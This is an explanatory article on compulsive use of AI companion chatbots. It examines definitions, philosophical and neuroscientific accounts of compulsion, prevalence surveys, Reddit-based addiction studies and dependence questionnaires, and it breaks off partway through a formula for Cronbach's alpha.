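# Compulsive Use of AI Companions and Whether It Is Value Capture

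## What is an AI companion, and when is its use compulsive?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance, roleplay or emotional support. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose. Replika, launched in 2017, lets users design a friend or partner, and Character.AI offers conversations with many characters. Other people use general-purpose chatbots this way, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which their makers do not sell mainly as companions. Users describe comfort from these conversations, and some also describe problems. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged relevant to teenagers. The posts include accounts of support and of practising for difficult conversations, as well as accounts of dependence and of disrupted school and social lives. Because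 the researchers searched for words about attachment and overuse, the posts cannot be used to estimate how common these experiences are.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion in much the same way, as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. A definition limited to apps sold as companions would leave out people who confide in ChatGPT. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used ChatGPT as a confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant.

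### How a conversation works

A session looks much like texting a friend. The person opens the app, types a line or two, and reads a reply within seconds. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines chat histories from 130 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The users' messages averaged about 20 words and the chatbots' replies 38. The median user had 47 turns of conversation, but a few very long histories raised the mean to 439. Topics varied widely. One person asked the chatbot for a story about its "life as a spy". Another told Replika about a spouse's infidelity and, when it replied with a question about the user's name, angrily demanded that it pretend to be human for once. In 41 of the 155 transcripts, the user only acted out a story.

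Each reply comes from a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text would continue. The model carries nothing over from one session to the next. The software around it provides continuity by giving it a description of the character, some stored notes about the user, and the latest messages before each reply. The model then continues this text with the character's next line.

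A persona is the description of the companion's character. Each character on Character.AI has its own personality and background, and may be based on a real or fictional person or invented by the user, according to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families. Replika users choose an avatar, a name and a type of relationship. People who turn a general-purpose chatbot into a companion write the persona themselves.

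Memory is the system's stock of notes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can draw on. Systems differ in what they store. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source companions and assistants. GAIA, an assistant, uses only the user's own statements as evidence about the user. Miru, a companion, also stores the model's impressions of the user and of how the relationship is going, so a mistaken guess can become part of the character's memory. When the system makes a remark that shows familiarity with the user, the user can't tell from the conversation whether it is based on something they said or on the model's impression.

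The simplest way to add voice is with software that turns the user's speech into text and the reply into synthetic speech, so the user can have something like a phone call with the character. Some companions also produce text unprompted. Feng and colleagues describe timers that run the model while the user is away and let it send the first message. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that after a conversation of more than fifty exchanges, a Nika AI companion writes a journal entry about it, including a description of its feelings.

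The phrases in the title of Namvarpour and colleagues' paper describe what these parts do together. Replies that fit what the user has just said provide a responsive present, memory provides a shared past, and the persona provides a recognisable someone. The chatbot doesn't have to feel anything for this to work, and knowing how it works may not spoil the effect. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One had set the timer that woke her companion, but she was still moved when it woke and looked up a school she had once mentioned she regretted not attending. She said that the waking was programmed, but that what to do next was something "he decided at that moment".

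### Heavy use, attachment, dependence and compulsion

That woman was plainly attached to her companion, but she may not have used it too much, needed it to stay calm, or wished she could stop. Four invented users show how someone can have some of these traits without the others.

Hana spends three hours most evenings writing a fantasy serial with a Character.AI character. She sleeps well, drops the serial for a week when friends visit, and would choose the hobby again. This is heavy use, which means a large amount of time or many sessions, with or without harm or loss of control.

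Walter, a widower, talks to his Replika chatbot for ten minutes each morning. He is fond of it and would be sad if the service closed, but when he feels low he calls his daughter. He has an attachment to the chatbot, meaning an affectionate bond, but he uses it very little.

Denise cannot settle after a bad day until she has talked it through with ChatGPT. When the service goes down for an evening, she panics. She is emotionally dependent on the chatbot, because she needs it to manage her feelings and its absence distresses her. She has thought about the arrangement and considers it better than anything she had before.

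Piotr opens his companion app in bed to say goodnight and is often still typing an hour later. He has decided several times to keep to ten minutes, and has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it. He isn't very fond of the character, and he spends a third as much time as Hana does. But his use is compulsive, which means that it continues despite his own considered wish to do less of it.

Real people can have several of these at once, which is one reason studies confuse them. Time is the easiest to measure and probably the least informative. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants' reported behavior did not match time-based measures of AI dependence. Survey researchers more often use the term problematic use, which *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) defines as engagement that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes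 with other parts of life. This is close to compulsive use, but it also requires interference. If Piotr's late nights did not affect his work or home life, he would still be acting against his own wish, but he might not count as a problematic user.

Confiding in a chatbot is also weak evidence of compulsive use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies real conversations with language models, warns against counting a user as even mildly attached merely because the user shares trauma, health worries or family conflict. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, included sharing one's private life among 14 behaviours they treated as signs of emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that has become more intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. They found at least one of these behaviours in 63.2% of the 114 conversations that were not pure roleplay. But sharing one's private life and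 treating the chatbot as a genuine companion made up 62% of all the instances they counted, and Hana, Walter and Denise could all have behaved in these ways. Nguyen and colleagues also hold that attachment can be meaningful without harm and that no single behaviour on their list establishes dependence, so the 63.2% is best read as a rate of intimacy that includes some dependence.

Among the rarer codes, coders marked emotional dependence 178 times, in 16 transcripts, but compulsive return to the chatbot only once. They agreed less on the compulsive return code than on any other they could assess, and none of the language models the team tested as detectors found the one instance. Compulsion may be rare among these users, but the data could hardly have shown it. Half of the people whose files had usable timestamps had chat histories covering a few hours or less. A chat log also records that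 Piotr came back, but he may never have typed that he had decided not to.

### Frankfurt's two addicts

Piotr differs from Hana in his attitude to his own wish to keep talking. The usual vocabulary for such attitudes comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open the app. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be rid of, some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel the craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. More often, people want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A person's will, in his terms, is the desire that does move them to act.

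Frankfurt then imagines addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always fights it in vain. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. So he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. His will is not free either, since he would take the drug whatever he thought about it. Yet on Frankfurt's account he takes it freely, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

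Piotr resembles the unwilling addict. He wants to keep typing, he wants to sleep, and he wants the desire to sleep to be the one he acts on. Knox and colleagues use a cigarette to make the same point about design. Giving one to someone who wants it now but also wants to quit smoking serves the first-order desire at the expense of the second-order one. An app that answers Piotr at one in the morning is like the person who gives the cigarette.

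Denise is nearer to the willing addict, but she approves of leaning on ChatGPT, while he approves of the need itself. She would match him only if she found she could settle without ChatGPT and then tried to get the need back.

Frankfurt also describes the wanton, who follows whichever desire is strongest and has no view about which ought to be. Adults can be wanton about particular habits, and some users are probably wanton about their use of AI companions. Until they reflect on that use, it is neither endorsed nor compulsive, and they may first reflect on it when a researcher asks.

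Watson asks why a second-order desire, which is only one more desire, should have any authority over the first. The question matters for anyone who asks users what they want. In an essay in the same volume, he answers that people also value things, which means judging them good, and that valuing differs from desiring. Suppose a Replika user wishes she used it less, but only because her friends would laugh. Such a case is plausible, since Manoli and colleagues cite research in which Replika users met with disapproval and hesitated to tell others about the relationship. Her wish comes from embarrassment, and she may not think that using it less would be better. This is why the definition of compulsive use refers to a considered wish. Endorsed use, its opposite, is use that the person approves of on calm reflection and would choose again.

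### Liking and wanting

Neuroscience offers another distinction, between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together. In the 1980s the dominant theory was that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards, and the field moved away from it only gradually, from the 2000s on. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount how experiments on rats had changed their own minds earlier. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can measure liking without words. If dopamine produced pleasure, drugs that block it should have stopped the lip-licking, but they did not. Even rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, and that never ate or drank of their own accord, still licked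 their lips when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder but did not make them like it more.

Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, built a theory of addiction on this. They proposed that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive, so that reminders of the drug trigger stronger and stronger wanting while the pleasure stays level or declines. In one ten-year study cited in their later review, drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder reported more wanting over time, while their liking for alcohol stayed high.

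Wanting in this narrower sense is a pull, often set off by a cue, that a person may not notice. In one experiment, cocaine users pressed a button that gave a very weak dose more often than one that gave salt water, while insisting that both were worthless. Asking users whether they want to talk to their companion is therefore at best an indirect way to measure this pull.

The theory also helps explain what "compulsive" means. On some nights Piotr puts the phone down after ten minutes. Robinson and Berridge accept that addicts, too, often resist. They describe a motivational compulsion as one that "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it", so that a person may resist the urge many times and then give in when it returns. Use of a companion is compulsive if it fits this description. Whether it is also a behavioural addiction, an addiction to an activity such as gambling,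 depends on further criteria. Robinson and Berridge devised their theory for drugs and now extend it to some people with gambling, binge-eating and sexual compulsions, based on brain imaging. Extending it to chatbots would require separate evidence.

Liking and wanting are also distinct from endorsement. Piotr may enjoy every minute of the hour he wishes he had spent asleep. Someone else may get little pleasure from a nightly talk with a companion and still approve of it, as people approve of going for a run in the rain. Evidence that enjoyment is falling is therefore not enough to show that use is compulsive.

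### Two questions

The first question about companions is whether they cause use that people do not endorse. We cannot tell from Piotr's case alone, because someone who already struggles to get to sleep might have lost the same hour to television. Answering the question requires comparing people who use companions with similar people who do not, or comparing one design with another.

Companions may also change what people endorse. Watson objects that Frankfurt's account does not address where second-order attitudes come from, and asks whether the contented citizens of *Brave New World* might pass its test. Frankfurt does consider someone whom another person has deliberately made into a willing addict, and concludes that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. But that conclusion leaves open whether the addict's approval is any evidence that his life is going as it should. If months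 with a companion had taught Denise to prefer comfort that requires nothing of her, she would sincerely report that she endorses her use. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term value capture for one such change, in which a simplified value supplied from outside comes to dominate a person's reasoning in some part of life.

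## How many people use AI companions, and how many struggle to stop?

Published estimates of how many people use AI companions range from under 2% to almost 80%. They differ partly because the surveys covered different age groups, but more because they defined "AI companion" differently. Few researchers have asked whether people would like to use their companions less.

### Adults

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that a third (33%) of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Younger people and those who used AI heavily in general were more likely to have done so. Participants reported how often they used AI for these purposes on a seven-point scale from "Every day" to "Never", before a four-week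 trial of chatbots that differed in how far they sought a bond with the user. The researchers ran their studies between April and June 2025 and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race.

Kirk and colleagues also asked which products people had used. They report 68% for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and 5% for products designed for companionship. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey, gives these figures as shares of the people who reported any companionship use, not of all adults. On that reading, about 1.7% of the sample, or some 33 people, had used a dedicated companion.

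*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a figure twelve times as high. In a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults, 20.2% said they had ever interacted with a chatbot in the form of an AI companion. The question covered any past use, not just the past year, and the survey came later, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. The wording probably matters more. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to play a character might say they had interacted with an AI companion, but not pick out a dedicated companion from a list of products. Of those who said they had interacted with one, 31.1% had done so only once or twice, and 7.6% did so daily.

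Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for pay. Its members probably use more technology than most people. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 92.7% had used a language model, compared with a UK figure of 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which they cite. Matching a sample on age and gender does not correct for this, so both sets of UK figures are probably too high for the country as a whole.

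The Pew Research Center reports much lower numbers. In February 2026 it surveyed 5,119 US adults, mostly online, and asked those who use chatbots what they use them for (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One in ten of all adults said they use chatbots for "emotional support or advice", and 4% said "companionship". Only 3% used Character.AI. Among adults under 30, one in five used chatbots for emotional support, according to a chart from the same survey (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

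Pew's 4% and the 33% in Kirk and colleagues' survey come from different questions. Kirk and colleagues asked about company, social interaction and emotional support in one question, so a yes to any of them counted. Pew asked about companionship and support separately. Even if no one said yes to both, Pew's two figures would add up to only 14%, so the type of sample, and perhaps the country, must also explain some of the difference. Pew's 4% is the better figure for how many adults say they use chatbots for company, at least in the United States.

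### Teenagers

The most quoted figure about teenagers is that 72% have used an AI companion. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. The survey covered a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It found that 52% used companions at least a few times a month, including 13% who used them daily.

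Before answering, the teenagers read a definition that described AI companions as "like digital friends or characters" and gave chatting about your day or "anything on your mind" as an example. It included ChatGPT and Claude when people use them as companions, and excluded homework helpers. This is close to the definition used here, but it lets respondents decide what counts as companion use. A teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably say yes. When Robb and Mann asked how the teenagers used or saw companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program", 33% chose at least one social use, such as practising conversation, role-play or friendship, and 12% chose emotional or mental health support.

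Pew researchers McClain, Anderson and colleagues asked teenagers about particular activities instead, and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. They surveyed 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025, a sample size reported in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. The 12% matches Robb and Mann's figure for emotional support, so the two surveys roughly agree when they ask about a specific activity. Most of the 72% seems to come from the breadth of the category.

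Surveys can also define activities broadly. Common Sense Media's newer *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, surveyed in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems, which is about 32% of all the children. Some of the increase over Pew's 12% may be growth, but some may be because children can discuss a problem with a chatbot without thinking of it as getting emotional support.

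None of these figures shows that AI has replaced friends. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of teens, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent less. The organisation's chief executive nonetheless described a generation "replacing human connection with machines" in the survey's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*.

### What Character.AI users say and what they type

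Surveys also depend on people recognising their own behaviour in the question. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by checking for companionship in three ways among 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI.

The researchers first asked people to choose their main reason for using chatbots from a fixed list, and 11.8% chose companionship. When asked to describe in their own words their relationship with the chatbot they used most, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". The researchers also used language models to summarise and classify chat histories shared by 237 participants, 4,664 sessions in total. Of these participants, 92.9% had at least one conversation that counted as companionship.

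People who gave another main reason weren't necessarily hiding anything, since the question allows only one answer and many people have several reasons. Hana, who writes a serial with her character every evening, would choose entertainment. She might still call the character a friend, and a classifier would probably find affection in her chats. Of the participants who gave entertainment as their main use, 52.7% described the chatbot in relational language.

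The chat histories, by contrast, probably overstate companion use. A single companion-like conversation was enough to count someone as a user, and the average person shared about 20 sessions. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of sessions, but they acknowledge that some of what looks like companionship is part of a story. People who agree to share their chats may also differ from those who refuse.

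The 92.9% figure is hard to reconcile with another that Zhang and colleagues report, that 47.8% of people who did not name companionship as their main use had at least one companion-like conversation. Both figures can be right only if about 86% of those who shared chats had named companionship, compared with 12% of the full sample. The two percentages may have different denominators. The gap between 12% and 51% does not depend on the chat histories, so it is safer evidence that asking about main purpose misses a good deal of companion use. Pew's 4% may be too low for a similar reason, although Pew allowed people to choose more than one purpose.

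People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had lower well-being (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was stronger among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the amount of use alone would have given the opposite impression. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to name companionship. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show whether unhappy people turn to companions for company, companions make people unhappier, or both. Low well-being is also different from loss of control. Walter, the widower, might have low well-being without wanting to talk to his Replika less.

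### Users and hours

Companies count use directly, but they choose which counts to publish. Replika's chief executive said in August 2024 that it had 30 million users in total, while around 2 million were active, according to *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025), a report for the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank. The larger figure includes everyone who signed up and later left.

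Muldoon and Mullally also estimated from app-tracking data that English-language companion apps had 68 million monthly users and 16 million daily users worldwide in October 2025. These totals may count people who use several apps more than once. They also exclude people who confide in ChatGPT instead of a companion app, which is the more common practice if Kirk and colleagues are right about which products people use.

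Figures for time spent are harder to find. The widely cited one is that Character.AI's active users spend up to two hours a day on it. Muldoon and Mullally trace it to a March 2023 company blog post announcing an investment round. The figure is old, it comes from a company describing its success to investors, and "up to two hours" doesn't give an average. It also excludes everyone who had stopped using the app.

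Muldoon and Mullally's own survey produced very different results. They questioned about 1,150 people in the UK aged 18 to 24, again through Prolific, and 79% had used an AI companion at some time. When asked how long they spent with one each day, 45% said none, 47% said 30 minutes, 6% said an hour and only 2% said longer. These answers need some care, because more than half reported 30 minutes or more "each day", yet only 15% said elsewhere that they used a companion daily. The published answers also include nothing between none and 30 minutes, so anyone who talked for five minutes had to round down or up.

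### From 0.15% to 1.8 million people

The best-known estimate of attachment comes from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Under the company's guidelines, emotional reliance is identified by signs of an exclusive attachment that interferes with the person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

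A small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Gizmodo converted the October 2025 figures into about 1.2 million people and 5.4 million messages a week. In September 2026 OpenAI gave its number of weekly users as 1.2 billion. If the share has not changed, the calculation is now:

1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000 people a week.

The share may well have changed, because OpenAI has since replaced its models and trained the new ones to respond differently to emotional reliance. More people would also be affected over a year than in any one week, unless the same people showed these signs every week.

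Some of the 1.8 million may not be attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that catching enough real cases means accepting some false positives, and this problem is worse when a condition is rare. If 1,000 in every million users are truly attached, and a detector finds 800 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, it would flag about 1,800 people per million, or 0.18%. About 1,000 of them would be flagged by mistake. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own. The example shows only that a figure near 0.15% could come from a good detector that is still wrong about most of the people it flags.

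The detector will also miss people. Denise, who panics when ChatGPT goes down, might say so in a chat and be counted, but an equally dependent user who never mentions it would not be. Piotr, who has little affection for his character but cannot put the phone down, would probably not be counted however good the detector was. The 0.15% is an estimate of attachment that shows in chats, so it can't serve as an estimate of compulsive use.

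The 0.15% of ChatGPT users OpenAI flagged looks small because most people use ChatGPT for work or information. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 8% of American chatbot users had ever used one for companionship. If the same were true of ChatGPT's users worldwide, and if everyone OpenAI flagged belonged to that group, the flagged users would be about 1.9% of those who have used ChatGPT for companionship, a rate roughly twelve times as high. Neither assumption is safe.

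### Using it more than they would like

Muldoon and Mullally came closest to asking about compulsion. They asked the young adults in their survey one yes-or-no question about whether they sometimes felt dependent on a companion and used it "more than you would like". Of those who answered, 17% said yes.

This item combines two questions. Denise feels dependent on ChatGPT but is content with how much she uses it. Piotr uses his app more than he would like but might not call himself dependent on it. Neither can answer accurately, and some people in their position will have said yes and others no. Because the item says "sometimes", a person who once stayed up too late could also agree. The question also didn't ask whether people had tried to cut down.

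Kirk and colleagues cite a finding that half of Americans describe themselves as addicted to their phones. By comparison, 17% is not especially high. But people can apparently be dissatisfied with their use of a companion without spending long hours on it, because far fewer than 17% reported using one for more than half an hour a day.

Common Sense Media's 2026 survey included a clearer question on a different matter, how hard children would find it to give up AI for a month. Of the children who used AI, 20% said it would be very or somewhat hard, including only 4% who said very hard. Among daily users, 42% said very or somewhat hard. But the question covered every kind of AI, including search summaries and homework help, so a child may expect a hard month because essays would take longer. People can also find something hard to give up and still endorse using it, as many would with a car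 or a washing machine.

In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 15% of chatbot users said that using chatbots hurt their relationships with other people, 13% said it helped them, and 72% said it did neither. Harm to other parts of life is relevant to problematic use, but the question again covered chatbots in general, and people can notice a harm and still think their chatbot use is worthwhile.

The table gives several of these results as a share of both a narrower and a wider group. The conversions assume that nobody outside the narrower group would have said yes.

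| Finding | Share of a narrower group | Share of a wider group | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a dedicated companion in the past year (Kirk and colleagues) | 5% of those who used AI for company or support | 1.7% of UK adults surveyed | Use |
| Uses chatbots for companionship (Gottfried and colleagues) | 8% of chatbot users | 4% of US adults | Use |
| Uses a companion daily (Enock and Margetts) | 7.6% of those who had tried one | 1.5% of UK adults surveyed | Use |
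| Spends more time with companions than with friends (Robb and Mann) | 6% of those who had tried one | 4% of US teenagers | Use |
| Shows signs of heightened attachment in a given week (OpenAI) | About 1.9% of those who use ChatGPT for company, on the assumptions above | 0.15% of weekly users | Attachment |
| Would find a month without AI hard (Common Sense Media) | 20% of children who use AI | 17% of US children aged 9 to 17 | Reliance on any kind of AI |
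| Sometimes feels dependent and uses a companion more than they would like (Muldoon and Mullally) | About 22% of those who had tried one | 17% of UK 18- to 24-year-olds surveyed | Dependence and loss of control, mixed together |

None of these is a reliable estimate of how common compulsive use is, and there does not appear to be one elsewhere. To count people like Piotr, researchers would have to ask a representative sample whether they had decided to use a companion less, had failed to do so, and still thought the decision was right. Addiction questionnaires adapted for chatbots cover some of this, but they have their own problems.

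The number of compulsive users is very uncertain. If Pew is right that 4% of American adults use chatbots for company, and one in five of them has lost control of that use, then compulsive users make up 0.8% of adults, or roughly two million people. If only one in a hundred has, the number is closer to 100,000. The surveys published so far give little basis for choosing between these estimates.

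## Does heavy companion use meet the criteria for a behavioural addiction?

Heavy companion use alone does not meet the criteria for a behavioural addiction, because none of the usual definitions uses hours of use as a criterion. Some heavy users describe the symptoms in those definitions, including failed attempts to stop and damage to their schoolwork. But most of the evidence comes from Reddit posts and questionnaires, which cannot establish that someone has a disorder.

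### Three standards

Psychiatry recognises few behavioural addictions. As Vasiliu (2026) explains in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, includes gambling disorder but treats internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Neither lists a disorder of chatbot use, so researchers borrow criteria written for other activities.

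Companion researchers most often borrow from the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who described six components of addiction:

- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- Tolerance: the person needs more of it for the same effect.
- Withdrawal: the person feels bad when they can't do it.
- Conflict: it interferes with the rest of their life.
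- Relapse: they try to cut down and fail.

Griffiths intended a behaviour to count as an addiction only when all six are present.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder: preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance, loss of control, loss of other interests, continued excessive use despite knowing about the problems, deceiving others about how much one plays, gaming to escape, and functional loss, such as losing a job or a relationship. A person needs to meet at least five within 12 months, and can do so without loss of control or functional loss.

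ICD-11 lists fewer criteria for gaming disorder but requires all of them: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority given to gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern normally lasts at least 12 months and must cause significant distress or impairment.

These standards do not pick out the same people as the earlier definition of compulsive use. Piotr, who has twice deleted his companion app and reinstalled it, has impaired control. But his hour of typing in bed has not pushed aside his other interests, so he would probably not meet the ICD-11 standard if it were adapted for chatbots. Denise, who panics when ChatGPT goes down, shows withdrawal and uses the chatbot to manage her mood, but she can't have relapsed because she has never tried to cut down. Hana's three hours of fiction most evenings might meet only the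 criterion of preoccupation.

### What people write on Reddit

Shen and colleagues searched Reddit for people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. Using words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", they collected 794 posts and comments from 14 forums. In 334 of these, the writer described their own addictive use, and 197 of the 334 mentioned at least one symptom.

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) did a similar study of teenagers. They searched the Character.AI forum for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit". They then used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17 and checked the results by hand, which left 318 posts from 291 accounts. A researcher matched what the teenagers wrote to Griffiths' components, dividing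 most components into several narrower codes.

| Griffiths' component | Shen and colleagues: entries, out of 197 with symptoms | Namvarpour and colleagues: most frequent code, out of 318 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 (55.3%) | Feeling attached to bots: 43 (13.5%) |
| Conflict | 63 (32.0%) | Frustrated about own use: 60 (18.9%) |
| Relapse | 45 (22.8%) | Describing a relapse: 15 (4.7%) |
| Withdrawal | 38 (19.3%) | Upset by updates: 22 (6.9%) |
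| Mood modification | 28 (14.2%) | Improves mood: 13 (4.1%) |
| Tolerance | No count | Use that started out innocent: 13 (4.1%) |

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable because Shen and colleagues left out the 137 entries that mentioned no symptom. With those included, salience falls from 55.3% to about 33% and relapse from 22.8% to about 13%.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the entries into three types. In 125 entries the person was immersed in fictional worlds ("Escapist Roleplay"), in 86 the person was attached to a chatbot as if it were human ("Pseudosocial Companion"), and in 13 the person could not stop asking questions ("Epistemic Rabbit Hole"). The other 110 had no clear type. The roleplay group was larger than the companion group, although public discussion of companions tends to be about lonely people who fall in love with them. The two groups described relapse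 about equally often (22.9% of the roleplay entries with symptoms and 22.4% of the companion entries), but difficulty managing emotions was about twice as common in the companion group (36.2% against 16.9%). The types overlap, since many roleplayers are fond of their characters, but the figures fit the idea that people can lose control of their use without treating the chatbot as a partner.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered far more material by using a language model to analyse 248,830 posts from seven forums. The model extracted 8,207 exchanges between a user and a companion, assigned each companion a role, such as friend, soulmate or coach, and marked any of Griffiths' components it found. Salience was common with soulmates (32% of exchanges) and romantic partners (29%). But the model found disruption to daily life most often with coaches (25%), followed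 by guardians (19%) and friends (17%).

A chatbot that gives advice seems unlikely to do more damage than one that plays a lover. One possible explanation for the difference is that people who want a coach often already have trouble at work or at home, and mention it in their posts. The model also counted weak evidence as signs of addiction. One user wrote that sending a companion a picture of a burrito had left them "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The model marked this as both mood modification and salience, but by that standard most people with a crush would show signs of addiction. In a check of 40 exchanges, its accuracy on addiction signs was 0.80.

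*Frictionless Love* is also not fully independent of the Drexel study by Namvarpour and colleagues. Its instructions to the model illustrate each of the six components with an example, and all six examples closely match quotations in the Drexel paper. Any agreement between the two studies about what addiction to a companion looks like is therefore partly due to these shared examples.

### Cases and rates

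Searching for posts that contain "addict" and "quit" selects people who feel addicted and want to quit, so it can't show how common they are. Researchers would also have to count heavy users without complaints, who rarely post about having none. Dividing the 318 posts by the Character.AI forum's more than 2.5 million members would not give a rate either, because most people who struggle probably never post about it, and those who do may use other words.

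The percentages measure how often posts mention a symptom, not how common the symptom is, even among people who struggle. Someone asking a forum how to stop may not list every symptom. If 4.7% of the teenagers' posts describe a relapse, the rest may include many by people who relapsed and did not mention it, as well as some by people who had not yet tried to stop.

A larger sample does not fix this. For their later study of 3,930 posts, Namvarpour and colleagues again favoured posts about attachment and overuse.

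The percentages describe the 318 posts, not teens in general. In about a quarter of the posts, the poster gave emotional or psychological support as a reason for using Character.AI. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*, which reproduces Drexel's press release under its own summary, reports this as roughly 25% of teens turning to AI companions for mental health advice or to cope with isolation.

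Posts are much better evidence that cases exist than of how common they are. In one entry, paraphrased by Shen and colleagues to protect the writer, a person keeps deleting and reinstalling the app, has lost interest in old hobbies, and feels physical pain in the chest when doing anything else. The researchers could not verify any single account, but 45 entries describe failed attempts to cut down, and it would be strange if all of their writers were exaggerating. Doctors use published case reports in the same way, to learn that something can happen before anyone knows how often it does.

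### How researchers build a dependence scale

In principle, questionnaires avoid the problem of self-selected posts, because researchers can give them to anyone. Vasiliu counts at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use. Researchers usually turn the criteria for an existing addiction into statements, ask people how much they agree with each, and add up or average the answers.

Some studies borrow whole questionnaires. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* describes a scale adapted from a ten-item smartphone addiction scale by replacing the smartphone wording with AI wording and adjusting several items for students. Another scale, with six items, began as a measure of problematic use of conversational AI. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* quotes one of its statements, "I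 tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success", where GAI means generative AI. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* quotes another, "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more."

The statement about cutting down comes close to measuring compulsive use. However, researchers average all six answers on this scale, so someone who has failed to cut down can get the same score as someone who just has stronger urges.

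The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 statements on topics such as preoccupation, loss of control and impairment. Yu and colleagues developed it in 2024 with 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that scores rose with time spent on ChatGPT and with depression. *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026) describes how researchers checked a Turkish version. Five translators put the statements into Turkish and five others translated them back. Three experts reviewed the result, 20 people discussed the wording in interviews, and 301 adults then completed the scale.

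The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. If the answers to every statement vary by a similar amount, it is

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r),

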